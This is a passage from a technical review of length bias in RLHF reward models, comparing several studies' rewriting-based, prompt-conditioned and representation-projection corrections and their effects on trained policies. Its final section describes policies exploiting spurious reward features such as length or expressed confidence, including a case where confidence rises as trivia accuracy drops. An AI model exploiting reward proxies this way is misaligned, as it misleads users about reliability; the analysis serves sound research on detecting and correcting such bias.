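The length effect is the padded version's score minus the short version's. Comparing the detailed version with the padded one measures the effect of detail at a fixed length, and comparing the version with more items with the padded one measures the effect of item count. Writing the six items once as prose and once as a list would test the effect of structure. Separately trained models can score on different scales, so researchers should compare how often each version wins, or divide each model's score gaps by the spread of its scores. People should judge the same versions, because only human judgments can show which changes are improvements.

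The versions with more detail and more items would show whether balancing changes the weight the reward model gives to content. If balancing only adds a length penalty, as in the two-feature calculation, detail and extra items will raise the score about as much in the balanced models as in the control. If balancing makes the reward model rely more on a proxy for length, one or both will raise the score more in the balanced models.

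## Training on rewritten responses that separate length from content

The padded and detailed answers proposed above as test material can also be used as training data. Developers who balance a dataset can only choose among the pairs it already contains. Few natural answers are long with little content or short with a lot, so the data may contain hardly any pairs that show whether people like length itself or what usually comes with it. Developers can create such pairs by having a language model lengthen a response without changing its content, or change its content while keeping its length the same.

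In the earlier example with two features, people ignored length, but balancing taught an ideal reward model to subtract 1.25 for every 100 extra tokens. Suppose the developer instead keeps every pair and adds new ones in which one response is a padded copy of the other. People who ignore length would pick the padded copy half the time, and only a length weight of zero fits those choices. But if the developer always labels the padded copy as rejected, the reward model learns a length penalty, which is correct only if people dislike padding.

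### Five length bins and a test for flipped preferences

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) started with 699,000 preference pairs from seven sources. They sorted responses into five length bins, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens, and treated two responses in the same bin as equally long. They kept pairs in which the preferred response fell in a higher bin than the rejected one, discarded pairs whose responses were four bins apart, and sampled 50,000 of the remaining pairs.

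GPT-4o-mini then wrote two kinds of variant. Content-fixed variants add or remove filler, repeat points, paraphrase or change the format to move a response into the other response's length bin. Length-fixed variants stay in the same bin but change the response's information, for example by removing details or replacing facts. For a response about a musician's fourth studio album, a content-fixed variant adds filler such as a remark on how fascinating his long career is, while a length-fixed variant changes "fourth" to "fifth".

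The researchers next look for preferences that depend on length. Suppose a reference reward model scores response A above a shorter response B. They replace A with a content-fixed variant, A′, that is about as long as B. If B scores higher than A′, the preference has flipped. They also lengthen B to match A. They count a pair as length-biased if more than half of its variants flip the preference, which happened in 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%). The share would probably be lower in ordinary data, because people had preferred the longer response in every pair of this sample.

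The new training set has two parts. The first contains 198,778 flipped pairs, with the new winner, B, labelled as chosen over A′. The second contains 213,699 pairs, with an original response labelled as chosen over its own length-fixed variant, which the researchers assume is worse.

In both parts, the two responses are about equally long. Kim and colleagues also have pairs with the same content and different lengths, but they use these only to find flips, and they leave ties out of training. This limits what the new pairs can teach. Suppose a reward model's score is

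score = content score + w × length

When two responses are equally long, their length terms cancel, so the loss does not depend on w, the weight on length. Such pairs therefore provide no training signal that would create a length preference in a reward model trained from scratch, and no direct signal that would remove one from a model that already has it.

### Results for the reward models and policies

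Kim and colleagues trained one reward model from the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. They also retrained an existing reward model of the same size, once in full and once through a small adapter that leaves the original weights fixed. The table compares these three models with the existing reward model before retraining and with ODIN, which they rebuilt on OpenLLaMA-3B. The last column gives accuracy on pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers. In these pairs, people preferred a response that was at least two bins shorter.

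| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Preferred response much shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 48.6% | 29.3% | 24.9% |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 21.9% | 46.3% |
| New, trained from OpenLLaMA-3B | 48.6% | 27.8% | 50.8% |
| Existing model, retrained in full | 50.6% | 27.6% | 49.3% |
| Existing model, retrained with an adapter | 49.7% | 28.8% | 24.8% |
| Random scores | 50% | 25% | 50% |

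The paper gives the existing model's average RewardBench 2 score as 25.0%, but the five category scores average 29.3%, which is the figure used here.

The existing model chose the longer response in three-quarters of the Chatbot Arena pairs. Two of the corrected models chose it about half the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that they reduced length bias without harming general performance. But a reward model that gave random scores would do about as well on all three tests, and the existing model was already close to chance on the general benchmarks. Kim and colleagues also plot score against length. The corrected models' scores changed little with length, but so would random scores.

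Full retraining may have overwritten much of what the existing model had learned, since its accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions fell from 72% to 49%. The adapter version kept its chat accuracy, at 73%, but also its preference for longer responses. Kim and colleagues attribute that preference to the limits of training only an adapter, but the equal-length pairs also provided no direct training signal to change how much weight the model gave to length.

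The policies are better evidence that the corrected models learned something useful. Kim and colleagues trained policies from the same starting model and compared the policies' answers on AlpacaEval with those of Llama-2-7B-chat.

| Policy trained with | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model (starting policy) | 25.7% | 17.0% | 2,061 |
| Existing reward model | 28.5% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
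| ODIN | 11.3% | 12.2% | 1,026 |
| Corrected reward models (two policies) | 30.7%, 32.6% | 36.1%, 37.2% | 1,072, 1,118 |

The two corrected policies wrote answers about half as long and won slightly more often even before the adjustment. Random rewards would be unlikely to produce this combination. The advantage held when Kim and colleagues replaced Llama-2-7B-chat with newer models. With Llama-3.1-8B, the adjusted win rate was 12.5% for both corrected policies, compared with 7.1% for the policy trained with the existing reward model.

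The comparison with ODIN is weaker. The researchers trained the ODIN policy with different software, and the paper gives the maximum response length as 128 tokens in one place and 1,024 in another. The policy also did much worse than the model it started from, so the training may have gone wrong.

### Whether a rewrite changes only length

The method assumes that a response's content can be separated from its length, that a rewrite can change one while preserving the other, and that a reward model's preference between equally long responses reflects the quality of their content.

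Changes in structure don't fit the first assumption. Kim and colleagues let structure vary while "content" stays fixed, and they use one prompt to turn prose into a bulleted list. In the prompt's example, a sentence naming speed, accuracy and scalability becomes a list that puts each word in bold and adds a claim about it, such as that speed determines efficiency. The rewrite therefore adds structure, bold text and content as well as length. Since many reward models favour bold text even when length is fixed, a flip in preference after such a rewrite may have little to do with length.

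The second assumption fails when there isn't enough filler to remove. The study includes pairs up to three bins apart, and moving a 400-token answer down three bins means cutting at least three quarters of it. Few good answers contain that much filler, so if the shortened answer loses, it may be because the cut removed useful detail. The answers in a "matched" pair can also differ widely in length, since the fourth bin runs from 204 to 377 tokens.

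Kim and colleagues used a classifier to remove rewrites that had changed the wrong thing, but they trained it on those same rewrites, labelling all content-fixed variants as equivalent to the original and all length-fixed variants as different. The classifier could learn to recognise which kind of prompt had produced a variant. If the shortening prompts regularly removed detail, it would have learned to label the shortened responses as equivalent anyway. It passed about 99% of both kinds of variant.

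The third assumption determines the labels. People originally preferred the longer response, but the new label follows the reward model's ranking after the rewrite. Suppose people chose A for its detail and the rewrite removed that detail. Labelling B as better than A′ may then be correct, but it doesn't show that A won because of its length.

The length-fixed pairs have a similar problem, because the variants aren't always worse. One prompt asks GPT-4o-mini to add relevant examples. The resulting variant for the musician names two hit songs, and many readers would prefer it to the original.

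### Adding a feature to the rejected response

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses a simpler design and collects human judgments of its test rewrites. It covers five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). The researchers further trained four reward models already trained on the Skywork preference data.

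To correct for a feature, they take pairs in which neither response has it and ask GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They leave the chosen response unchanged, so only the rejected response has the feature. They made 1,000 pairs for length and 750 for structure. How they selected the length pairs is unclear, because they count the longer response in any pair as having the feature, which rules out every pair of unequal length.

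For testing, the reward models compared pairs of responses, one with the feature and one without, that GPT-4o had rewritten twice, as in RATE. Three people also judged each pair, for 100 questions per feature. Before correction, the reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. People usually didn't think the extra length improved these answers, so the reward models' preference looks like a shortcut.

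The next table shows how the correction for each feature changed the reward models' choices, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Chose the version with the feature | Disagreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
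| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

The length correction made the reward models choose longer versions less often, but it isn't clear that they agreed with people more than before. Always labelling a feature as bad is risky, as the results for structure show. Before correction, the reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. Correcting for structure moved them away from people's preferences, though the increase in disagreement is small enough to be due to chance. Average RewardBench scores hardly changed for any of the corrections.

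The study reports each correction only on the features it targeted, so it doesn't show whether correcting for one feature changes the preference for another. After a joint correction with 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, the reward models chose the longer version 45.2% of the time, about the same as after training on 1,000 length pairs alone. The 500 length pairs may have been enough to produce this result, or the jargon and vagueness pairs may also have reduced the preference for length.

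Rewriting a response for length can change other features too. GPT-4o is instructed to make the response longer and change nothing else, but in the paper's example it turns a short sentence about the benefits of exercise into one that mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol levels. This adds detail and jargon. A reward model trained to reject such text may learn to reward detail less in general.

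### Changing the prompt instead of the response

In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) change the training prompts and keep the responses the same. They first showed that ordinary reward models hardly use the prompt, which means the models can't learn which questions need a long answer. When they replaced each test prompt with an unrelated one, a model based on Qwen2-1.5B still agreed with the human label on 64.4% of pairs, compared with 63.9% for the correct prompts. Across six models, at least 85% of choices stayed the same.

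Their method turns each preference pair into two further comparisons, each between two prompts for the same response:

- The chosen response should score higher under the original prompt than under a version with a length limit that the response breaks.
- The rejected response should score higher under a version with a length limit that it meets than under the original prompt.

Suppose the question is why the sky is blue, and the chosen answer has 120 words while the rejected one has 80. The first comparison could add "in 50 words or less" to the question, which should lower the chosen answer's score. The second could add "in 100 words or less", which should raise the rejected answer's score.

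Write x for the original prompt, x₁ for the version whose limit the chosen response breaks, and x₂ for the version whose limit the rejected response meets. The new comparisons contribute

loss = −log σ(s(x₁-free) − s(x₁)) − λ log σ(s(x₂) − s(x₂-free))

where the first two scores are for the chosen response, the last two are for the rejected response, "free" marks the original prompt x without the limit, and λ sets the weight of the second comparison. The model also trains on the original pairs in the usual way.

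Each new comparison has the same response on both sides, so the reward model can't choose between them by the response's length, detail, structure or style alone. It has to check the response against the prompt. Using the same response also means no language model has to write anything for the training data.

Cai and colleagues argue that the reward model learns to separate requests about length from the quality of the content. That is plausible, but the new comparisons don't directly train the model to ignore length when the prompt doesn't mention it. The benefit may come partly from making the model's scores depend more on the prompt, which random-pair augmentation also does. Both comparisons are necessary, because a model trained with only the first learned to lower the score whenever the prompt set a length limit, even if the response met it.

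To test for length bias, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, making the better response longer in one version and shorter in the other, so always choosing the longer response would score 50%. Across six base models, ordinary reward models scored between 54.3% and 60.8%, ODIN between 56.1% and 67.6%, and the new method between 69.6% and 73.1%.

The size of this gain is uncertain because the methods may have been tested on different pairs. Most of the percentages for the ordinary models and ODIN correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 376. Five of the six for the new method don't, but those five correspond to a whole number out of 312, as do the reported results of a separate test on following length instructions.

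Cai and colleagues also trained a small policy, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B. Its average response length was 597 with the ordinary reward model, 336 with ODIN and 277 with the new method, and its win rates were 40%, 45% and 49% respectively.

### What preference for length remained

The three studies' main results can't be ranked against each other, because they measure different things on different responses.

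| Study | Measure | Before correction | After correction | Responses tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Accuracy when people preferred a much shorter response | 25% | 49–51% (without the adapter) | Chatbot Arena answers as written |
| *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* | How often the longer version won | 60% | 45% | GPT-4o rewrites of answers to Chatbot Arena questions |
| Cai and colleagues | Accuracy when the better response is longer half the time | 54–61% | 70–73% | GPT-4o rewrites of OpenAssistant answers |

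None of these figures is a correlation between length and score. The result from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* comes closest to a length effect, although its rewrites can add detail as well as length. Cai and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite each preferred test response at three lengths with the same meaning. In their plots, the ordinary model's score rises with length, ODIN's fluctuates and the new model's stays nearly flat. This suggests that length had little effect on the new model's scores for these rewrites.

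The corrected models chose the longer version 45% of the time. That is slightly less than half, but people chose it only about a third of the time, so whether the models still favour length depends on the standard. On other responses, people may want more length. Zhao and colleagues question even their own target of zero correlation, since people often favour thorough answers and some prompts explicitly ask for them. The best standard is what people choose between the same two responses, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* is the only one of the three papers that collected such judgments on its rewrites.

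The figures also don't come from several ordinary answers to the same prompt, so they can't be compared with the 0.62 correlation that remained after balancing on RLCD.

### Traces of the rewriting model

Language models leave traces of their own style when they rewrite text, as RATE showed for GPT-4o. If the rewritten response is usually the rejected one, a reward model can lower its training loss by recognising the rewriter's style. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the rewritten response is rejected in every new pair. In Kim and colleagues' training set, slightly more than half of the pairs contain an original response and a rewrite, and the rewrite is always rejected.

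In the flipped pairs, when the original winner was the longer response, the rejected rewrite is a shortened text and the chosen rewrite is a lengthened one. A reward model could learn from this to favour wordy phrasing among equally long responses. The corrected policies give short answers, which suggests that this effect didn't dominate, but Kim and colleagues don't test for it. Their classifier checks meaning but not style, and they acknowledge that their method assumes content and length can be cleanly separated.

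The double rewrites in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* should cancel out the effects of GPT-4o's style during testing. But GPT-4o also wrote the training examples, so the tests don't show that the correction works on padding written by people or other models. The researchers acknowledge that their synthetic changes may not cover the ways features such as length vary in natural text.

Cai and colleagues avoid the problem in training, but their test still depends on rewrites. GPT-4o generates both responses in each test pair and checks that each rewrite is as good as the original, while a program checks their lengths. The researchers note that GPT-4o has its own length bias, which makes it an imperfect checker. Their prompt for lengthening a rejected response also asks for relevant details, so some of the longer versions may be better.

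If the same model rewrote both responses in every training pair, the reward model could not use that model's style to predict the label. Neither Kim and colleagues nor *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* built training pairs this way.

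## Recent reward models trained on curated data

Reward models can also penalise long answers. Balancing the WebGPT data produced a slight preference for shorter responses, and Fein and colleagues, who tested five reward models, found that some of the strongest open ones score correct answers lower when they are wordy. The oldest of the five, released by the OpenAssistant project in 2023, builds on DeBERTa, a small language model. Three others, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, share training data but start from different language models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 8 billion and 0.6 billion. The fifth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and also starts from Llama 3.1 8B.

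### A maths test that holds correctness fixed

Fein and colleagues lengthened correct solutions to maths problems without changing the answers. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, 100 times. For each question, they picked one correct and one incorrect solution, then had the same model add explanation to the correct one until it was at least two to three times its original length. On average, the original correct solutions have 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the lengthened ones 477.

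Each reward model compares the incorrect solution with the concise correct one and then with the verbose correct one. Its accuracy in each comparison is the share of questions on which the correct solution scores higher. The incorrect solution is the same both times, so any gap between the two accuracies comes from the rewriting. The gap is the verbose accuracy minus the concise accuracy, so a positive gap means that the model rewards verbosity and a negative gap means that it penalises it. Scoring the verbose solution below the concise one counts as a fault only if the verbose one also scores below the incorrect solution.

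| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The DeBERTa model can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they are about equally long, but it usually picks the correct one when that one is much longer. The four newer models instead penalise verbose solutions. The AllenAI model, for example, ranks the wrong solution first on 19% of questions when the correct one is concise and on 44% when it is verbose. The size of this penalty also varies among the three Skywork models, so training data alone doesn't determine it.

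The gap is not purely an effect of length, because the verbose solution is a rewrite and the other two are not. Rewriting may have added repetition or changed the style as well as adding words. It may also have introduced mistakes, and Fein and colleagues don't describe checking that the verbose solutions stayed correct. But mistakes are unlikely to explain most of the result. If a rewrite is wrong, both solutions in the comparison are wrong, and a reward model might pick each one half the time. On that assumption, about 80% of the rewrites would have to be wrong to produce the AllenAI model's drop.

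### Why the same models can score longer responses higher

Fein and colleagues also scored the responses in RewardBench 2, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual questions, maths and safety. The Spearman correlation between score and length was 0.37 for the AllenAI model, 0.27 to 0.47 for the three Skywork models and 0.61 for DeBERTa. So all four models that penalise wordy maths solutions tend to score longer responses higher on this benchmark.

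The two results are compatible because the maths test changes the length of one answer but not its correctness, while the benchmark correlation pools responses that differ in content and quality. Part of the correlation may therefore come from differences between prompts. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which needs one word, alongside questions that need several paragraphs.

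Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between length and reward among responses to the same prompt, using general prompts. Before any correction, it averaged −0.06 for the AllenAI model and between 0.07 and 0.13 for the Skywork models. These low values suggest that differences between prompts account for much of the overall correlation.

The small positive correlations that remain for the Skywork models could come from content. A longer answer to an open question often covers more of what the person asked, while a longer solution to an easy maths problem mostly repeats what the shorter one showed. The Skywork models could favour the longer answer and penalise the longer solution, like the ideal reward model in the earlier two-feature calculation.

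Some responses in RewardBench 2 are also not ordinary samples. Malik and colleagues instructed models to include subtle errors in some of the wrong answers, and produced others by using answers to a slightly altered question. In the safety section, the right response is often a refusal and the wrong ones comply. Right and wrong responses may therefore differ in length because of how the researchers made them, which would affect the correlation for any reward model that ranks them well.

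Fein and colleagues used a smaller Llama model to sample 64 solutions to each of 807 GSM8K questions. Among solutions to the same question, the four newer reward models' scores barely correlated with length (−0.02 to 0.03). Yet the same models penalise the verbose rewrites of solutions to the same kind of question. The penalty may begin only at lengths that ordinary solutions rarely reach, or something else in the rewrites, such as repetition, may lower their scores.

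### What the developers did to the training data

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data curated to remove a preference for verbosity, and they cite the two papers that introduced the newer models. Neither paper describes a data curation step with that aim.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe how they gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. They worked in two stages:

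- In the first stage, language models described each pair, including what a good answer to the prompt needs and how to judge it. Human annotators used these descriptions, search engines and other language models to check the labels on some of the pairs. The developers trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs it got wrong, and had language models label similar pairs with human-checked examples as a guide. They repeated this eight times and accumulated about a million pairs.
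- In the second stage, no people took part. The developers kept or relabelled the remaining pairs according to whether earlier reward models and language-model judges agreed with the original labels.

This process could still have changed how the reward models treat length. The guideline for a particular pair might include an instruction to mark down padding. The second stage could also spread a preference for longer or shorter responses, because a reward model that gives long answers lower scores will tend to contradict labels that favour them. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that filtering reduces spurious correlations, but they don't split the agreement rates by which response was longer.

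The Skywork reward models' results on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style and length of responses, suggest that they don't generally dislike long answers. The model based on Llama-3.1-8B was right on 95.0% of pairs when the two responses matched in style and 86.5% when the wrong one was more polished. For the model based on Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 54.8%. The models therefore still lean towards the more polished response, although formatting could produce this result without any preference for length.

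The curation improved accuracy. After the eight rounds of the first stage, reward models trained on the curated pairs averaged 79.0 across benchmarks, compared with 72.2 for models trained on the pairs with their original labels. But none of the comparisons between curated and uncurated data measures whether the models prefer longer responses.

The AllenAI model fits the explanation even less well. The released model's scores match those of one of the 120 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained while developing their benchmark. That model was trained on two combined datasets. The larger has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the smaller has 80,000 pairs that the Skywork developers selected from existing datasets for an earlier series of reward models. The AllenAI model, which has the largest verbosity penalty, thus learned mostly from the judgments of a language model, and language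 models used as judges tend to favour longer answers. Malik and colleagues describe no correction for length in either dataset. They compare reward models trained on each dataset alone and on both together, but report only accuracy.

All four newer models were developed using the 80,000 Skywork pairs or, for Skywork-Reward-V2, a version of that set. This data could be the source of the penalty, but that is doubtful because the reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also learned from Skywork preference data and favoured longer answers. Those answers were to general questions, however, so the same data could still teach a penalty that appears only in maths.

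The newer models may also have acquired the penalty without any correction for length. If long solutions to easy problems in their training data often contained mistakes, a reward model could have learned to give such solutions lower scores. The test shows only that the models penalise verbose solutions, so "overcorrection" is a guess about the cause.

No published comparison isolates the effect of curation on this penalty, but researchers could make one with existing models. They could run the maths test on the reward models that Liu and colleagues trained with and without curation, and on those that Malik and colleagues trained on each dataset separately. If curation causes the penalty, models trained on curated pairs should show a larger penalty than models trained on uncurated pairs from the same source.

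### Removing the verbosity direction

Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Just before the model produces a score, it represents the prompt and response as a vector. The researchers average these vectors separately for verbose and concise correct solutions, and take the direction from the concise average to the verbose one. They then remove each vector's component along that direction, and the model computes the score from what is left.

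Write h for the representation of a response and p for the verbosity direction, scaled to length 1. If the score comes from a single linear layer with weights w, then

corrected score = original score − (p · h)(w · p)

The first factor, p · h, is how far the response lies along the verbosity direction. The second, w · p, is how much the reward model's final layer rewards or penalises that direction. The correction lowers the scores of verbose responses if the layer rewards verbosity and raises them if the layer penalises it, so it works on both kinds of bias. It makes the average scores of the verbose and concise versions exactly equal on the solutions used to find the direction.

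The table shows the gap on the maths test before and after the correction, as well as accuracy and the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 before and after it.

| Reward model | Maths gap (points) | RewardBench 2 accuracy | RewardBench 2 correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | 26.4% → 24.2% | 0.61 → 0.07 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 89.4% → 89.5% | 0.27 → 0.31 |
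| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 69.8% → 69.0% | 0.47 → 0.50 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 85.4% → 85.4% | 0.30 → 0.31 |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 79.8% → 77.9% | 0.37 → 0.44 |

The correction closed about three-quarters of the gap for three of the four newer models, but only about a quarter for the Skywork model based on Llama-3.1-8B, whose gain in accuracy on verbose solutions could have been due to chance. Accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than one point in all four. The DeBERTa model's gap almost vanished, but only because its accuracy on verbose solutions fell to 47%, which left it with no useful signal once its preference for verbosity was removed.

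Rewriting may cause some of the remaining gap even without a length penalty. If it raises some scores and lowers others, with no change on average, a reward model that usually ranks the correct solution first will still lose accuracy, because there are more correct rankings to overturn than wrong ones to fix. The same effect could account for a few points of the original gaps.

One direction in a reward model's representations captures most of the difference between verbose and concise solutions, though not in every model. A simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly from the AllenAI model's representations, but it did no better than chance after the researchers removed one direction. In the smallest Skywork model, the classifier still ranked a verbose solution above a concise one 77% of the time after the removal.

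The correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than one point. Fein and colleagues conclude that it does no significant harm, but their statistical test treats any loss of less than five points as acceptable. They say five points is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

The correlations moved in different directions, as the formula predicts. DeBERTa's nearly disappeared because the correction took points away from long responses. The AllenAI model's rose because the correction restored points, mostly to responses of more than 2,000 characters. The smaller changes in the Skywork models are within or close to the margin of error. For the one based on Llama-3.1-8B, the corrected value lies outside its printed confidence interval, so the exact figure is uncertain. The maths test shows a much smaller length bias in the AllenAI model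 after the correction, although the correlation alone would suggest that the bias had grown.

It is less clear whether the AllenAI model's higher scores for long responses are an improvement outside maths. If the model had been wrongly marking down good long answers on RewardBench 2, removing the penalty should have raised its accuracy there, but accuracy fell by about two points. The direction came from maths solutions alone, and verbosity may mean something different in other kinds of answer. For best-of-N selection on general prompts, Fein and colleagues derived a new direction from answers to those prompts instead of reusing the maths one.

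## What policies learn from a reward model corrected for length

A developer usually checks a corrected reward model by scoring a fixed set of responses. In use, a policy searches for responses with high scores, which may combine length, detail and tone in ways that are rare in the fixed set. A correction can therefore pass the check and still fail in use. Lamparth and colleagues work out when this can happen. In one form of the failure, which they call reward bias substitution, the policy moves towards exploiting another feature after the first is corrected, and its answers don't get better.

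### Why the corrected feature reads zero

Lamparth and colleagues measure how strongly a score depends on each feature by its linear reliance, the weights in the best linear fit of the score to a list of features:

g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φs]

Here Φ is the list of a response's features, s is its score, and E is the average over the test set. The single-feature correction subtracts the fitted contribution of the feature the developer wants to remove:

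corrected score = s − g₁φ₁

Suppose the two features are length, L, and expressed confidence, C, and that all quantities are measured relative to their averages. The fit splits every score into three parts:

s = g₁L + g₂C + remainder

On the test set, the remainder is uncorrelated with both L and C. Subtracting g₁L leaves g₂C + remainder, so if the developer repeats the fit on the same test set, the weight on length is exactly zero and the weight on confidence is still g₂. This happens with any reward model, so the zero weight is not evidence that the correction worked.

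A corrected score can still correlate with length when the weight on length is zero. If longer responses in the test set tend to sound less confident, a corrected score that rewards confidence will fall as length rises. The weight also doesn't measure the effect of length alone, because the fit holds only the listed features fixed. If the list omits detail, the weight on length includes some of the score's reward for detail.

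### How one correction can have different effects

In theory, reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(s/β), where s is the response's reward score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the features are normally distributed among the starting policy's responses, this shifts their averages by an amount that depends on the reward model's weights and on how the features correlate.

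This invented example uses β = 1, a weight of 1 on length and a weight of 0.5 on confidence. The table shows the trained policy's averages without and with the correction, measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's averages.

| Correlation of length and confidence in the starting policy | Average length | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.8 → −0.2 | 0.1 → 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.0 → 0 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
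| +0.4 | 1.2 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 0.5 |

Every row uses the same reward model and the same correction. In the first row, the correction makes the policy more confident, although the reward for confidence hasn't changed. Without the correction, the reward for length pushes the policy towards long answers. This policy tends to hedge in long answers, which offsets the reward for confidence, and the correction removes that effect. In the last row, the same correction makes the policy less confident.

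Real reward models aren't linear, so the weights also depend on the responses used to estimate them. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a score that curves upwards with length. The estimated weight on length was 1.0 on a test set of typical responses and −1.4 on a set whose responses were 1.5 standard deviations shorter. Subtracting the contribution of length estimated from the second set therefore increased the reward for length.

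A correction can also change the spread of the scores. If it halves every score gap, each pair keeps its ranking, so accuracy on labelled pairs stays the same. But a policy trained by reinforcement learning behaves as if the developer had doubled the drift penalty. Best-of-N selection avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking.

### The possible outcomes, and a theorem about telling them apart

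Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policies trained with and without it. They check whether true quality changed and whether the average of any spurious feature changed, other than the one the correction targets. A feature is spurious if true quality doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other listed features are fixed.

| True quality | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
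|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

In this table, whether a reward model counts as overcorrected depends on the policy's quality, so a reward model that penalises length isn't necessarily overcorrected. Overcorrection can happen because the correction was too strong, or because the corrected feature carried real information about quality, as length often does.

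Their main theorem shows that developers cannot use scores on a fixed test set to distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. A single reward model with a single correction can produce all four outcomes, depending on the starting policy, without any change in accuracy, length correlations or any other statistic computed from the test responses. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of those responses.

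The proof uses three features: length, a second spurious feature, and content. True quality equals content, and the reward model adds up all three with equal weight. The test set doesn't involve the starting policy, so changing that policy can't change any test result, but it does change what the trained policy writes, as in the confidence example. The next table gives the four cases with β = 1.

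| Outcome | Correlation of length with second spurious feature | Correlation of length with content | Change in second spurious feature | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Harmful substitution | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The 0.1 stands for any positive number below 0.5. The policy in the substitution row shows less of the second spurious feature than before, which still counts as substitution because the definition includes changes in either direction. This doesn't affect the theorem, since changing the first correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 makes the feature rise without changing the quality figures.

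The theorem has limits that matter in practice:

- It assumes that the test responses don't come from the starting policy. If they do, and the developer knows β, weighting each response by exp(s/β) gives an estimate of what the trained policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely writes.
- It shows that the four cases are possible, not how common they are. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which benchmark accuracy predicted policy outcomes fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.
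- The framework assumes that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks down for features that count things in a response, since a short response has room for only so many. Item count and paragraphs, two of the main proxies of length, are of this kind.

A second theorem shows that measurements of both trained policies' responses are enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which use the same measurements. These measurements are hard to obtain because someone has to measure true quality and decide which features are spurious.

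### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on general instructions. The reward came from the Skywork reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B, minus a penalty for length:

reward = s − λ × tokens / 100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each setting. The policies then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. For the trivia questions, the policies answered in their own words and gave the probability that each answer was right.

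| | Starting policy | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

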